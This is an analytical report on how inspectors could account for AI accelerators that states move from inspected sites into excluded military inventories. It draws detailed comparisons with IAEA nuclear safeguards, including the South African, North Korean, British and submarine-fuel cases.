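# Accounting for AI accelerators moved from inspected into excluded military inventories

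## The accounting problem and how accelerators reach closed sites

AI accelerators are processors designed for training or running AI models. The best-known kind are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Large models need thousands of accelerators, so several researchers have proposed international agreements under which inspectors would count them and check how their owners use them. No such agreement is in force. A state negotiating one would probably insist on keeping foreigners out of its military and intelligence sites. Its accelerators would then be split between an inspected inventory, which inspectors may count, and an excluded inventory, which they may not.

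Suppose an agreement of this kind exists, and a member state reports that it has moved 10,000 accelerators from an inspected data centre to a classified one. Each has an entry in a chip registry, which records every accelerator's identifier, type, owner and location. Inspectors visit the data centre, confirm that the machines are gone and move their entries out of the inspected account. A rival state now wants to know how many accelerators the classified site holds. Concluding that it holds at least 10,000 requires evidence that the shipment arrived. The rival's planners care mostly about the upper limit, which the declared transfer alone does not establish, because the site may already have held accelerators or received others from elsewhere.

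### What inspectors would count

An accelerator is a packaged component small enough to carry by hand. A server is a computer containing a few accelerators, ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network connections, and a rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* describes a current rack, the first of its model in the US military, with 72 accelerators (GPUs) and 36 CPUs on 18 trays. At 72 per rack, 10,000 accelerators fill 139 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. Moving that many racks is hard to hide, but a few dozen loose accelerators would fit in a van.

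Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia sells a CPU and its attached GPUs together as a "superchip". The Grace Hopper superchip has one GPU and the newer Grace Blackwell superchip has two, so a declaration of 1,000 superchips could mean 1,000 accelerators or 2,000.

Racks, servers and accelerator boards carry printed serial numbers. Forging a label is about as easy as reading one, and an inspector who reads only the server's label will not notice if someone has removed the boards inside. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs also store a serial number that software can read. From the H100 generation on, Nvidia also builds a private cryptographic key into the silicon of each chip. To check a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a fresh random number. The chip returns a signature that only the holder of that key could produce, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate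 from Nvidia.

Forging a chip's printed label is not enough to pass that test. But the chip needs power and a connection to answer, so an inspector cannot test chips packed in a crate on a loading dock. A valid signature also shows which chip answered, but not where it is. Finally, the inspector has to trust the manufacturer's list of keys, which a state that makes its own accelerators would control.

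A plain count of chips ignores differences in their computing capacity. The usual remedy is to count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak arithmetic speed divided by the H100's speed at the same numerical precision. Nvidia's published figures are about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100 and about 2,250 trillion for the newer B200, so one B200 is worth roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 are worth roughly 23,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

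H100-equivalents measure a chip's arithmetic but not its memory bandwidth, so a ceiling set in that unit limits only arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under US export limits. It counts as about 0.15 of an H100 on 16-bit arithmetic, yet it moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, which matters a good deal for running a trained AI model. If a registry records each chip's model, a rival can at least redo the conversion with different weights for arithmetic and memory.

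### Routes into the excluded inventory

Accelerators that a defence ministry buys directly from the maker and installs at its own closed sites never enter the inspected account. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wants to do this on a large scale. Its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) include $29.5 billion for a programme called the AI Arsenal, which would pay for hardened data centres at several sites and an initial fleet of GPUs. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official described the programme as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The data centres are to meet the security standard for rooms in which US officials handle intelligence secrets, and it is hard to imagine a government letting foreign inspectors into one.

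Physical transfer, the route in the example of the 10,000, leaves more traces, because inspectors have already counted the machines that disappear. The receiving site also has to be prepared, because Grace Blackwell systems need a great deal of electricity and specialised liquid cooling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. US agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years to build suitable halls. If American intelligence agencies could not house these machines at short notice, other states would probably struggle to install 139 racks of them secretly in an old bunker.

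Accelerators can also change inventories without moving. The clearest case so far is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips. The laboratory inaugurated it in 2024, and researchers used it in its first year for open research on problems such as materials science and the resilience of the energy grid. In 2025 the laboratory switched it to a classified network for nuclear weapons work and other national security research. NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, wrote that this had been the plan from the start, and mentioned a change of network but not of building. Under an agreement that excluded classified networks from inspection, 2,560 accelerators would have left the inspected inventory that year, and monitoring shipments at the gate might well have missed the change.

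A contractor's data hall could also move from the inspected to the excluded inventory if its owner signs a military customer. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes money for capacity that contractors both own and operate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies cannot quickly bring a commercial data centre up to the standard for classified work. This delay is useful to a rival, because its inspectors would have some chance of noticing the building work before they lose access.

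Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House defence spending bill now requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military installations. A commercial data centre on military land is a harder case because it could belong to either the inspected or the excluded inventory, depending on whether the agreement classifies sites by land, owner, operator or network. If negotiators don't specify which, a state can shrink or enlarge its inspected stock by relabelling sites.

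An officer who rents an inspected accelerator over a network changes what the chip is doing but leaves it where inspectors can count it. US intelligence agencies can work on some problems this way, over unclassified networks that run in the same commercial data centres as everyone else's traffic, but they risk exposing secrets. Their classified models also run in the cloud, mainly on Amazon Web Services, but in data centres physically separate from the commercial ones, on networks that never connect to the public internet. Those accelerators belong in the excluded inventory even though a private company runs them.

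Rented use also calls for different evidence. Cloud companies' billing records already show chip-hours and accelerator types (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but they do not cover machines that customers keep on their own premises. Developers can also rent in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists among the difficulties of tracking hardware. A military could therefore have access to more computing than even a sound upper bound on the hardware at closed sites would indicate.

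### How much classified AI computing there is

Public figures for the United States are mostly in dollars. The Department of War has requested $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", including regional computing centres at home and abroad and containerised units for field use. The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion appears to be the procurement share of that sum. The quantity columns for this equipment are blank in the budget tables.

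A rival could try to estimate the number of accelerators by dividing the budget by the price of a chip. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $29.5 billion would buy some 940,000. That is too many, because the same money has to pay for hardened buildings, power and cooling. If half of it went on buildings, the figure would drop to 470,000. The estimate may also be too low in H100-equivalents, because newer chips tend to offer more arithmetic per dollar. A budget line can therefore suggest little more than an order of magnitude here.

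Most of this money is in a $350 billion package that has not yet passed. The administration wants to pass it by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that it was unclear in mid-November whether enough Republicans would support it. Later that month, *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time to pass it by reconciliation. The bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding. That is about a fifth of the package, so most of it still depends on reconciliation.

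By May 2026 the White House had secretly approved the intelligence agencies' own request for $9 billion for advanced chips and the facilities to run them, subject to congressional approval, and was redirecting $800 million to get some capacity sooner. In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud. Oracle (2026) announced an agreement to deploy its AI services on the Department of War's classified networks. A rival can infer demand from that announcement, but not the number of chips.

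Published chip counts are much smaller than these sums would suggest, with 2,560 superchips in Venado and 72 GPUs at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 10,000 Blackwell GPUs for Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and 100,000 for Solstice. The department said both systems were for scientific research and announced no plan to classify either. But Equinox alone is the size of the hypothetical transfer, and the same department oversees Los Alamos, where Venado moved from unclassified to classified use within about a year.

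Much less is public about China. Beijing publishes no budget line for military accelerators and has announced no count of them, so American analysts have nothing comparable to the US congressional papers that Chinese analysts can read. US export rules offer a little indirect evidence about which kinds of chips closed Chinese sites hold, but not how many. As of May 2026, the rules barred sales of Blackwell chips to China, which suggests that these sites hold some mixture of domestic chips, older or weaker imports, and smuggled chips.

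### Three questions behind a ceiling

Whether a rival can put a trustworthy upper limit on a closed site depends on three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Inspectors can confirm that 10,000 identified accelerators left the open site, but they cannot follow them into the closed site. Exaggerating arrivals does little damage to the rival's ceiling on the number of accelerators there, since it only makes the ceiling too high. False reports of removals are more serious. If the state declares that 2,000 accelerators came back out, or that it destroyed 2,000 inside, the rival is supposed to lower its ceiling, and a false report would push that ceiling below the true number. Inspectors can verify returned chips by their keys, but destruction inside the closed site is harder to check, and a cautious rival might refuse to subtract anything without seeing the remains.

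Inspectors can check whether all transfers were declared by counting the accelerators that remain at inspected sites. If the registry listed 50,000 accelerators at those sites and the state has declared 10,000 out, inspectors should find 40,000. If they find 39,400, then 600 are missing, and a prudent rival adds them to the closed site's total. Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades. The method requires looking inside the servers, because an empty board with the right label would otherwise pass for an accelerator.

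The hardest of the three questions seems to be whether the closed site obtained accelerators that were never in the inspected account, because the inspected books can balance exactly even if it did. The site may have held a stock before the accounting began. Its owner may have bought accelerators directly from the maker, as the AI Arsenal would, or obtained them from domestic factories. Smuggling is also possible, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that chips could go missing before anyone installs them in a secure enclosure. Export controls do not settle the question because, as Ansari argues, they presuppose an ability to check buyers after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, which they do not themselves supply.

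Evidence on this last question has to come from further up the supply chain. According to the UN board, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors who could count the chips leaving its factories would see most new accelerators before any military received them. They would still need separate estimates of the chips made before the count began and of those made in factories the count doesn't cover.

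## How nuclear accounting follows material and when it stops

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civil nuclear plants since 1962. It calls its combination of bookkeeping and inspection "safeguards". A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities. The terms come from a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. It is useful reading for anyone writing rules for a chip registry, because its drafters had to decide what to count, how often to report it, and when an item may leave the books.

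### Balance areas and the balance equation

A state divides its plants into material balance areas. A place qualifies if operators can determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out and can take stock of what is inside when necessary. An area can be a whole reactor site or a single store within a fuel factory. A state may ask for a special area around a production step that involves commercial secrets. This is about as close as the text comes to letting a state hide part of an inspected plant from inspectors.

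The state first submits an initial report of all the material under safeguards, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then submits inventory change reports and material balance reports for each area. An inventory change report covers receipts, shipments and other changes, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. For each batch, it gives the date, the area that sent the material and the area or other recipient that received it. A material balance report is due within 30 days of each physical inventory, when the operator establishes how much material is actually present. Between physical inventories, everyone uses the book inventory, which is the last physical inventory adjusted for all changes since.

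Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) writes the balance as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period and PE the one at the end. X is everything added in between, and Y is everything removed.

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, begins the year with 50 kg of plutonium. It takes in 800 kg and ships out 780 kg, so according to its records it should end the year with 70 kg. The operators measure 63 kg. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is (50 + 800 − 780) − 63, or 7 kg.

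A shortfall of 7 kg could be measurement error, even though it is close to the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount that could make one bomb. Nobody can measure plutonium dissolved in acid exactly, and for plants of this type the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% of throughput in closing a balance. On 800 kg of throughput, that is 8 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a shortfall of 7 kg or more in about one year out of five.

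If inspectors raised an alarm only above two standard deviations, or 16 kg, they would get a false alarm about once in 44 annual balances but would detect a real loss of 16 kg only half the time. Calculating balances more often helps, so some large plants supply the IAEA with stock data in near real time. Some uncertainty always remains, however. An inspection therefore formally concludes with a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

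Accounting is much easier when the material comes in separate, identifiable items, such as the fuel assemblies of a power reactor. Operators count these instead of weighing them, so MUF should be zero. Any other result points to a problem, which may be only a clerical mistake, but someone has to investigate it.

### What inspectors check for themselves

The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA audits them. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, make independent measurements, check the calibration of the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples to analyse. The IAEA also matches each shipment with its receipt. If the sender records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg, and inspectors may look into its causes.

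Inspectors count items, read their identifiers and test a random selection for dummies, because a container with the right identifier could be empty. The amount of testing varies. In one example from the glossary, inspectors count all the fresh fuel items and test enough of them to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

Seals and cameras monitor material when no inspector is present. A seal won't stop a determined person from opening a container, but it should show that someone has. Simpler seals carry a unique number and distinctive markings, and inspectors use each one only once. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening and closing. An intact seal saves inspectors a great deal of work because they have less need to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, and under the IAEA's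 rule, only a new check of the material itself can determine whether any is.

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points". For a reactor, the model agreement caps routine inspection at one sixth of a man-year, or 50 inspector-days. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the plant, though some visits may be unannounced. If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may extend to other places. It must consult the state first, and its Board of Governors can demand access if the case is urgent.

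### How material leaves the account

Termination of safeguards, the formal end of inspection duties on a quantity of material, is deliberately hard to obtain. The most common physical reason for it is that the material no longer exists in a useful form. For example, a reactor turns uranium into other elements, and a factory may dilute it into waste. The IAEA must determine that the material has been consumed, has become too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or is "practicably irrecoverable". Inspection does not normally resume, because there is nothing left worth inspecting. However, a state that has accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from 1997, must still report where it keeps or further processes certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium after safeguards on them have ended.

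Exported nuclear material moves from one state's account to another's. For shipments above one "effective kilogram" (1 kg of plutonium, or about 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5%), the exporting state normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping. Inspectors may then identify, measure and seal the consignment, but may not delay it. The exporting state remains responsible for the material until the recipient state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. If the recipient will not place the material under safeguards, the exporting state must arrange for the IAEA to receive the recipient's confirmation of the transfer within three months. Inspection can continue in the receiving country if that country's agreement covers the material, and it resumes in the exporting country if the material returns.

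A state may also want uranium for a non-nuclear purpose, such as making an alloy or a ceramic. The state and the IAEA must agree on the circumstances, and safeguards end only if both accept that nobody could practicably recover the uranium. If recovery is possible, the state can ask for an exemption instead, which is easier to reverse.

Exemptions also cover small amounts. At a state's request, the IAEA must exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with the uranium discounted according to its enrichment, and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The state only has to show that it is within the limits. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is a full significant quantity, but it would need enriching before it could be used in a bomb. Safeguards apply again if the state plans to process or store the exempt material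 together with safeguarded material.

These limits apply to the state as a whole, whereas the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for each cluster of chips. A per-cluster threshold also needs a national cap, or a state could accumulate a large exempt stock across many small clusters.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement separately lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion.

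### Checking an opening declaration in South Africa

The balance equation takes the opening inventory as given. If a state leaves 100 kg of plutonium out of its initial report and never moves it into a declared plant, the omission will not show up in MUF. Inspectors therefore ask whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is there, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors say the expression "correctness and completeness" came out of a discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, about whether the first implied the second.

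South Africa gave IAEA inspectors an unusually good chance to work on checking whether a state had declared all its nuclear material. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and six weeks later it declared a stock that included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is suitable for weapons. It did not mention that much of this uranium had recently been inside nuclear weapons. The IAEA's member states asked for assurance that the declaration was complete.

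Most of the uncertainty concerned a pilot enrichment plant that had produced the highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which contains about 0.7% uranium-235, into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, so a shortfall in the output could mean a hidden stock. The team calculated this balance and found an apparent discrepancy, which the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) acknowledged without giving its size. The likely source of the discrepancy was the depleted uranium. The plant's managers had thought it worth little money and had never set up a formal programme to control the quality of its measurements.

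In *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, Albright (2015) put the plant's total output at about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 68%. If the depleted stream held 0.3% uranium-235 (assumed here for illustration), that output would have required about 163 tonnes of natural uranium and left about 162 tonnes of depleted uranium. An error of 0.015 percentage points in the measured average enrichment of the depleted uranium would shift the balance by roughly 24 kg of uranium-235, close to the 25 kg significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

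So the team needed other evidence. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many going back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators, and outside laboratories dated samples of the paper and ink to check for forgery. The records covered the plant's feed, products and breakdowns, and its electricity consumption from 1980 on. From these the team could estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant had been capable of making, which set an upper limit on the stock.

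In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. An IAEA inspector later recalled that the agency would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself, because the declared stock was far too large to be only reactor fuel. By that September, after 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, the team had substantially reduced the discrepancy in the pilot plant's balance. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent and that the plant's capacity matched the declared output. A second discrepancy, at a larger plant that made low-enriched reactor fuel, had lower priority and was still unresolved.

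Albright's figures show that the weapons programme received about 478 kg of the total 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that operators blended almost 170 kg into reactor fuel. Of the weapons programme's share, 385 kg ended up in seven weapon cores, 88 kg became scrap for recycling and about 6 kg was lost. Subtracting the reactor fuel from the total leaves about 820 kg, which is fairly close to Albright's 1991 stock figure of "over 800 kilograms". These figures are too rounded to show a gap of 10 or 20 kg. Inspectors then spent years measuring traces of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which added a relatively small amount to the declared stock.

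The audit also traced the highly enriched uranium that had gone to the weapons builders and come back. It could not trace natural and depleted uranium, because the atomic energy corporation and the weapons builders had regarded it as ordinary metal and had not recorded the transfers.

South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted people to believe it, and it allowed inspectors to go anywhere they asked, including a military test site in the Kalahari. Even so, the team reported in 1992 only that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, which is probably as much as any such investigation can establish.

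North Korea shows what happens without that cooperation. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium from used fuel in a single campaign, but the plutonium and waste that inspectors sampled did not match this account. They could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused because they were military. The IAEA replied that military status did not exempt a relevant site from inspection, an argument it could make because the safeguards agreement had no general exclusion for military sites. Inspectors could not make that argument under an AI agreement with an excluded military inventory. Even with it, the IAEA did not gain access, and a decade later its *Report by the Director General*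 repeated that the agency could not verify the 1992 declaration.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material because they are discrete items, like fuel assemblies, rather than bulk material, like uranium powder. The target for material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore zero, and measurement error cannot mask a shortfall. Random testing also works well on chips. Suppose the registry lists 40,000 accelerator boards and inspectors count 40,000, but the owner has replaced 600 of them with dummies. If the inspectors open up and test 200 boards at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. They could then test the rest.

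Chips also have the advantage of being individually numbered, so inspectors can recognise one that returns from a closed site after three years. Uranium is harder to trace in this way. South Africa melted down its weapon cores before inspectors arrived, and ingots of the same enrichment are much alike. But identifiers help inspectors check that an inventory is complete only if they have the manufacturer's full list of them.

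The ways material can leave a nuclear account apply less well to chips. Running an AI model does not use up the processor, and chips have no equivalent of dilution. Non-AI use does not make a chip irrecoverable either, since a processor used for weather forecasting could later train a language model. The remaining ways out are export, exemption and witnessed destruction. The nuclear export rules look well worth copying, particularly the advance notice, the seals and the requirement that the recipient confirm arrival.

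Omitting chips from an opening declaration matters less each year, whereas omitted uranium stays dangerous indefinitely because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s from 2022 has the arithmetic capacity of only about 4,300 of the newer B200s, and will be equivalent to even fewer chips of later models. Errors in the opening inventory may eventually matter little to a rival worried about what a closed site can do in ten years. This is probably chip accounting's biggest advantage over nuclear accounting.

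Age alone does not justify subtracting chips from the count. Nuclear accountants can write off decayed plutonium-241 by calculation because they know its half-life is 14.35 years. Chip failure rates depend on workload and cooling, so a state's claim that 20% of its chips had burned out would need evidence. Obsolete chips that still work also remain useful for running smaller models.

Chips have no radiation signature, which makes them much harder for inspectors to track than nuclear material. Gamma and neutron detectors can register nuclear material as it passes through a gateway, and the waste from a reprocessing plant holds evidence of what the plant did. Such evidence exposed inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration. A chip in a crate emits nothing distinctive, and a data centre that closes after five years leaves no residue from which a laboratory could work out how many chips it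 held.

Chips need power to run, and electricity records were part of the evidence that inspectors used in South Africa. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A closed site with a supply of only 5 megawatts couldn't run them all at full power. It could still hold more chips than it can run, however, because chips in storage draw no power, and newer models do more arithmetic with the same power.

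Chips are easier to account for at the production stage than nuclear material is. INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing from the full accounting procedures, which start only when the uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Chip accounting could start at the factory, and TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. South Africa made its own highly enriched uranium in a single pilot plant outside safeguards, but a state would find it far harder to make leading AI chips that way. The obvious gap is China's domestic chipmakers, whose output would not be covered by accounting at TSMC.

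Sellers' records could help account for chips made before the accounting began. Inspectors in South Africa never saw the shipping documents for some imported uranium, because the government wanted to protect its suppliers. For chips, manufacturers and cloud companies outside the buyer's country hold much of the equivalent paperwork, and they have good commercial reasons to track processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. South Africa's plant managers had no such reason to measure their depleted uranium. Sales records would still not show where chips went after a buyer resold them or a smuggler obtained them.

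Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material matters. The IAEA designs its inspections around figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235, though these are debatable. There is no agreed number of accelerators at which a closed site becomes dangerous, and any number would have to change as software improves. Negotiators would still need to choose one, because otherwise nobody could judge how serious it was if 600 chips went missing.

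A closed military site would also not meet the IAEA's definition of a material balance area. Without a figure for the site's ending physical inventory (PE), inspectors could not calculate its material unaccounted for (MUF).

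## Nuclear material withdrawn for military use: Britain, Brazil and Australia

Each year Britain withdraws small amounts of nuclear material from international inspection for use at its defence establishments, notifying the IAEA in advance. Brazil and Australia are negotiating how the IAEA will treat the fuel in their planned nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactor designs are military secrets. These are the closest precedents for openly moving accelerators into a closed military inventory. In each case a government declares what goes in, and other states must decide how far to trust its figure for what the inventory holds.

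The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It does not require them to accept inspection. Britain volunteered its civil plants so that countries without nuclear weapons would not feel that inspection put them at a commercial disadvantage. Brazil and Australia must accept inspection, so they need a specific exception for submarine fuel. An AI agreement between major powers would probably look more like the British arrangement, since each party would already have military computing that it did not intend to give up.

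### Britain's withdrawals and the American list

Britain's present agreement with the IAEA took effect on 31 December 2020. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024), Britain accepts safeguards on its civil nuclear material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". It gives the IAEA a list of the plants, or parts of plants, that hold this material. For national security reasons, it can delete a plant from the list at any time, or withdraw some of the material from a plant that stays listed. Britain must give advance notice of either step but doesn't need the IAEA's consent. If the reason for excluding some material no longer applies, Britain must tell the IAEA that the material is available again.

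Inspectors in Britain therefore check that nobody has withdrawn material from civil activities except as the agreement allows, whereas inspectors in Australia check that nobody has diverted material to nuclear weapons. The British agreement allows any withdrawal for national security reasons, as long as Britain gives notice. The IAEA also chooses which of the listed plants to inspect, so material could leave some civil plants without an inspector ever having counted it.

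Britain has limited its use of this right through a political promise. In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the government undertook to stop withdrawing material from safeguards for use in nuclear weapons, to limit future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives, and to publish the details. The 2018 agreement kept the broader legal right, so a later government could drop the promise without renegotiating the agreement.

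The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which supervises Britain's civil nuclear industry, publishes the record of withdrawals. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)* lists 29 notifications. Twenty-six covered a total of 408 kg of depleted uranium that formed part of shielding containers, which defence establishments borrowed while replacing spent radioactive sources. The other three covered 5 g of uranium and less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium, for uses such as calibrating instruments. No site outside safeguards has material in such small quantities and suitable forms, so the military gets it from civil suppliers.

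Earlier lists look much the same. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in ONR's *Withdrawals for 2017*, *Withdrawals for 2021*, *Withdrawals for 2023* and *Withdrawals for 2024*.

| Year | Notifications of depleted uranium | Depleted uranium (kg) | Highly enriched uranium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 23 | 491 | 2 g, for radiation detectors |
| 2021 | 34 | 555.8 | Milligrams, for analysis |
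| 2023 | 29 | 472.5 | None |
| 2024 | 33 | 586 | None |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 | None |

The material Britain withdrew could not be made into a bomb. The 2 g of highly enriched uranium withdrawn in 2017 is less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity. If Britain gave notice of every withdrawal, the record is good evidence that it has kept its 1998 promise.

The record is nearly useless for estimating how much nuclear material the British military has. The 1998 review put the defence stock at 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. Almost all of it came from military production or from the United States, which has supplied enriched uranium under a 1958 defence agreement. Another American delivery would enlarge the stock without appearing in ONR's table, because the material would never have been in a British civil plant.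 Similarly, a list of declared transfers would omit accelerators that a defence ministry buys directly from the maker.

Adding up the annual totals is also misleading. The five years in the table come to about 2.5 tonnes of depleted uranium, but ONR describes the 2025 withdrawals as temporary, and the same containers may well go in and out several times. At an average of about 17 kg per notification, a few dozen containers withdrawn repeatedly could account for the whole total. ONR's annual list includes withdrawals but not returns, so a reader can't work out the balance at any date. A list of accelerator transfers would need to include both, preferably with serial numbers.

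The United States has a similar agreement, in force since 1980. The US gives the IAEA a list of civil facilities that have no direct national security significance, and the IAEA selects a few of them for inspection. The US may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. Excluding whole facilities suits cases like Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that moved to a different network but stayed in the same building. A government could remove a whole data centre from the list, and its accelerators would join the excluded inventory without being shipped anywhere. Inspectors would want a final count before the removal took effect, so the advance notice in the British agreement would be much more useful to them if it came with a right to make that count.

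### How paragraph 14 works

The NPT bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but not from putting a reactor in a warship. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, sets out the procedure for a country that wants to do so. No country has yet completed it. In 1987 Canada announced a plan for nuclear-powered submarines that would have required an arrangement under paragraph 14, but it cancelled the plan two years later.

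The state must first inform the IAEA of the activity and make clear that using the material in this way breaks no earlier promise of purely peaceful use, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended. The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The IAEA's agreement covers matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, but does not involve approving the military activity or receiving classified information about it.

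While the material is outside safeguards, the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. For uranium fuel, the most important part of the composition is the enrichment. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for example when a navy sends used fuel to a civil store.

How much inspectors can verify depends on when the military use begins. Suppose a country enriches 600 kg of uranium under inspection and sends it to a factory that makes submarine fuel. If the exclusion starts at the factory gate, inspectors cannot check a claim that 590 kg became fuel and 10 kg became scrap. If it starts only when the fuel is inside the reactor, they can first account for the factory's output and waste, and only the fuel in a small number of closed reactors is excluded. Negotiators on AI would have to decide whether an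 accelerator is excluded once it leaves an inspected data centre or only once technicians have installed it at the closed one. With the earlier date, a country could fill a warehouse with uninstalled accelerators that inspectors had no right to count.

Accounting for the material is also difficult after it comes back, because a reactor consumes some of its fuel. Fissioning a gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day of heat. A submarine reactor that averaged 15 megawatts for 33 years (an assumed figure) would fission about 180 kg, and one that averaged 12 megawatts would fission about 145 kg. The difference of 35 kg is more than a significant quantity. To calculate how much uranium should come back, inspectors would need the reactor's power history or measurements of the fission products in the used fuel, and navies are reluctant to reveal either. Accelerators are simpler in this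 respect, because if 10,000 are moved into the military inventory and none is destroyed, 10,000 should come back.

### Brazil's reactor on land and Australia's sealed power units

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start discussions on its submarine fuel. Its safeguards agreement also includes Argentina and ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspectorate. Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards, but the equivalent article in this agreement provides for "special procedures" for naval propulsion. Brazil could argue that this wording leaves more room for continued checking, but Tariq Rauf calls the Brazilian and Australian provisions essentially the same in scope in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026). Rauf is a former IAEA official who has criticised such exceptions since the 1980s.

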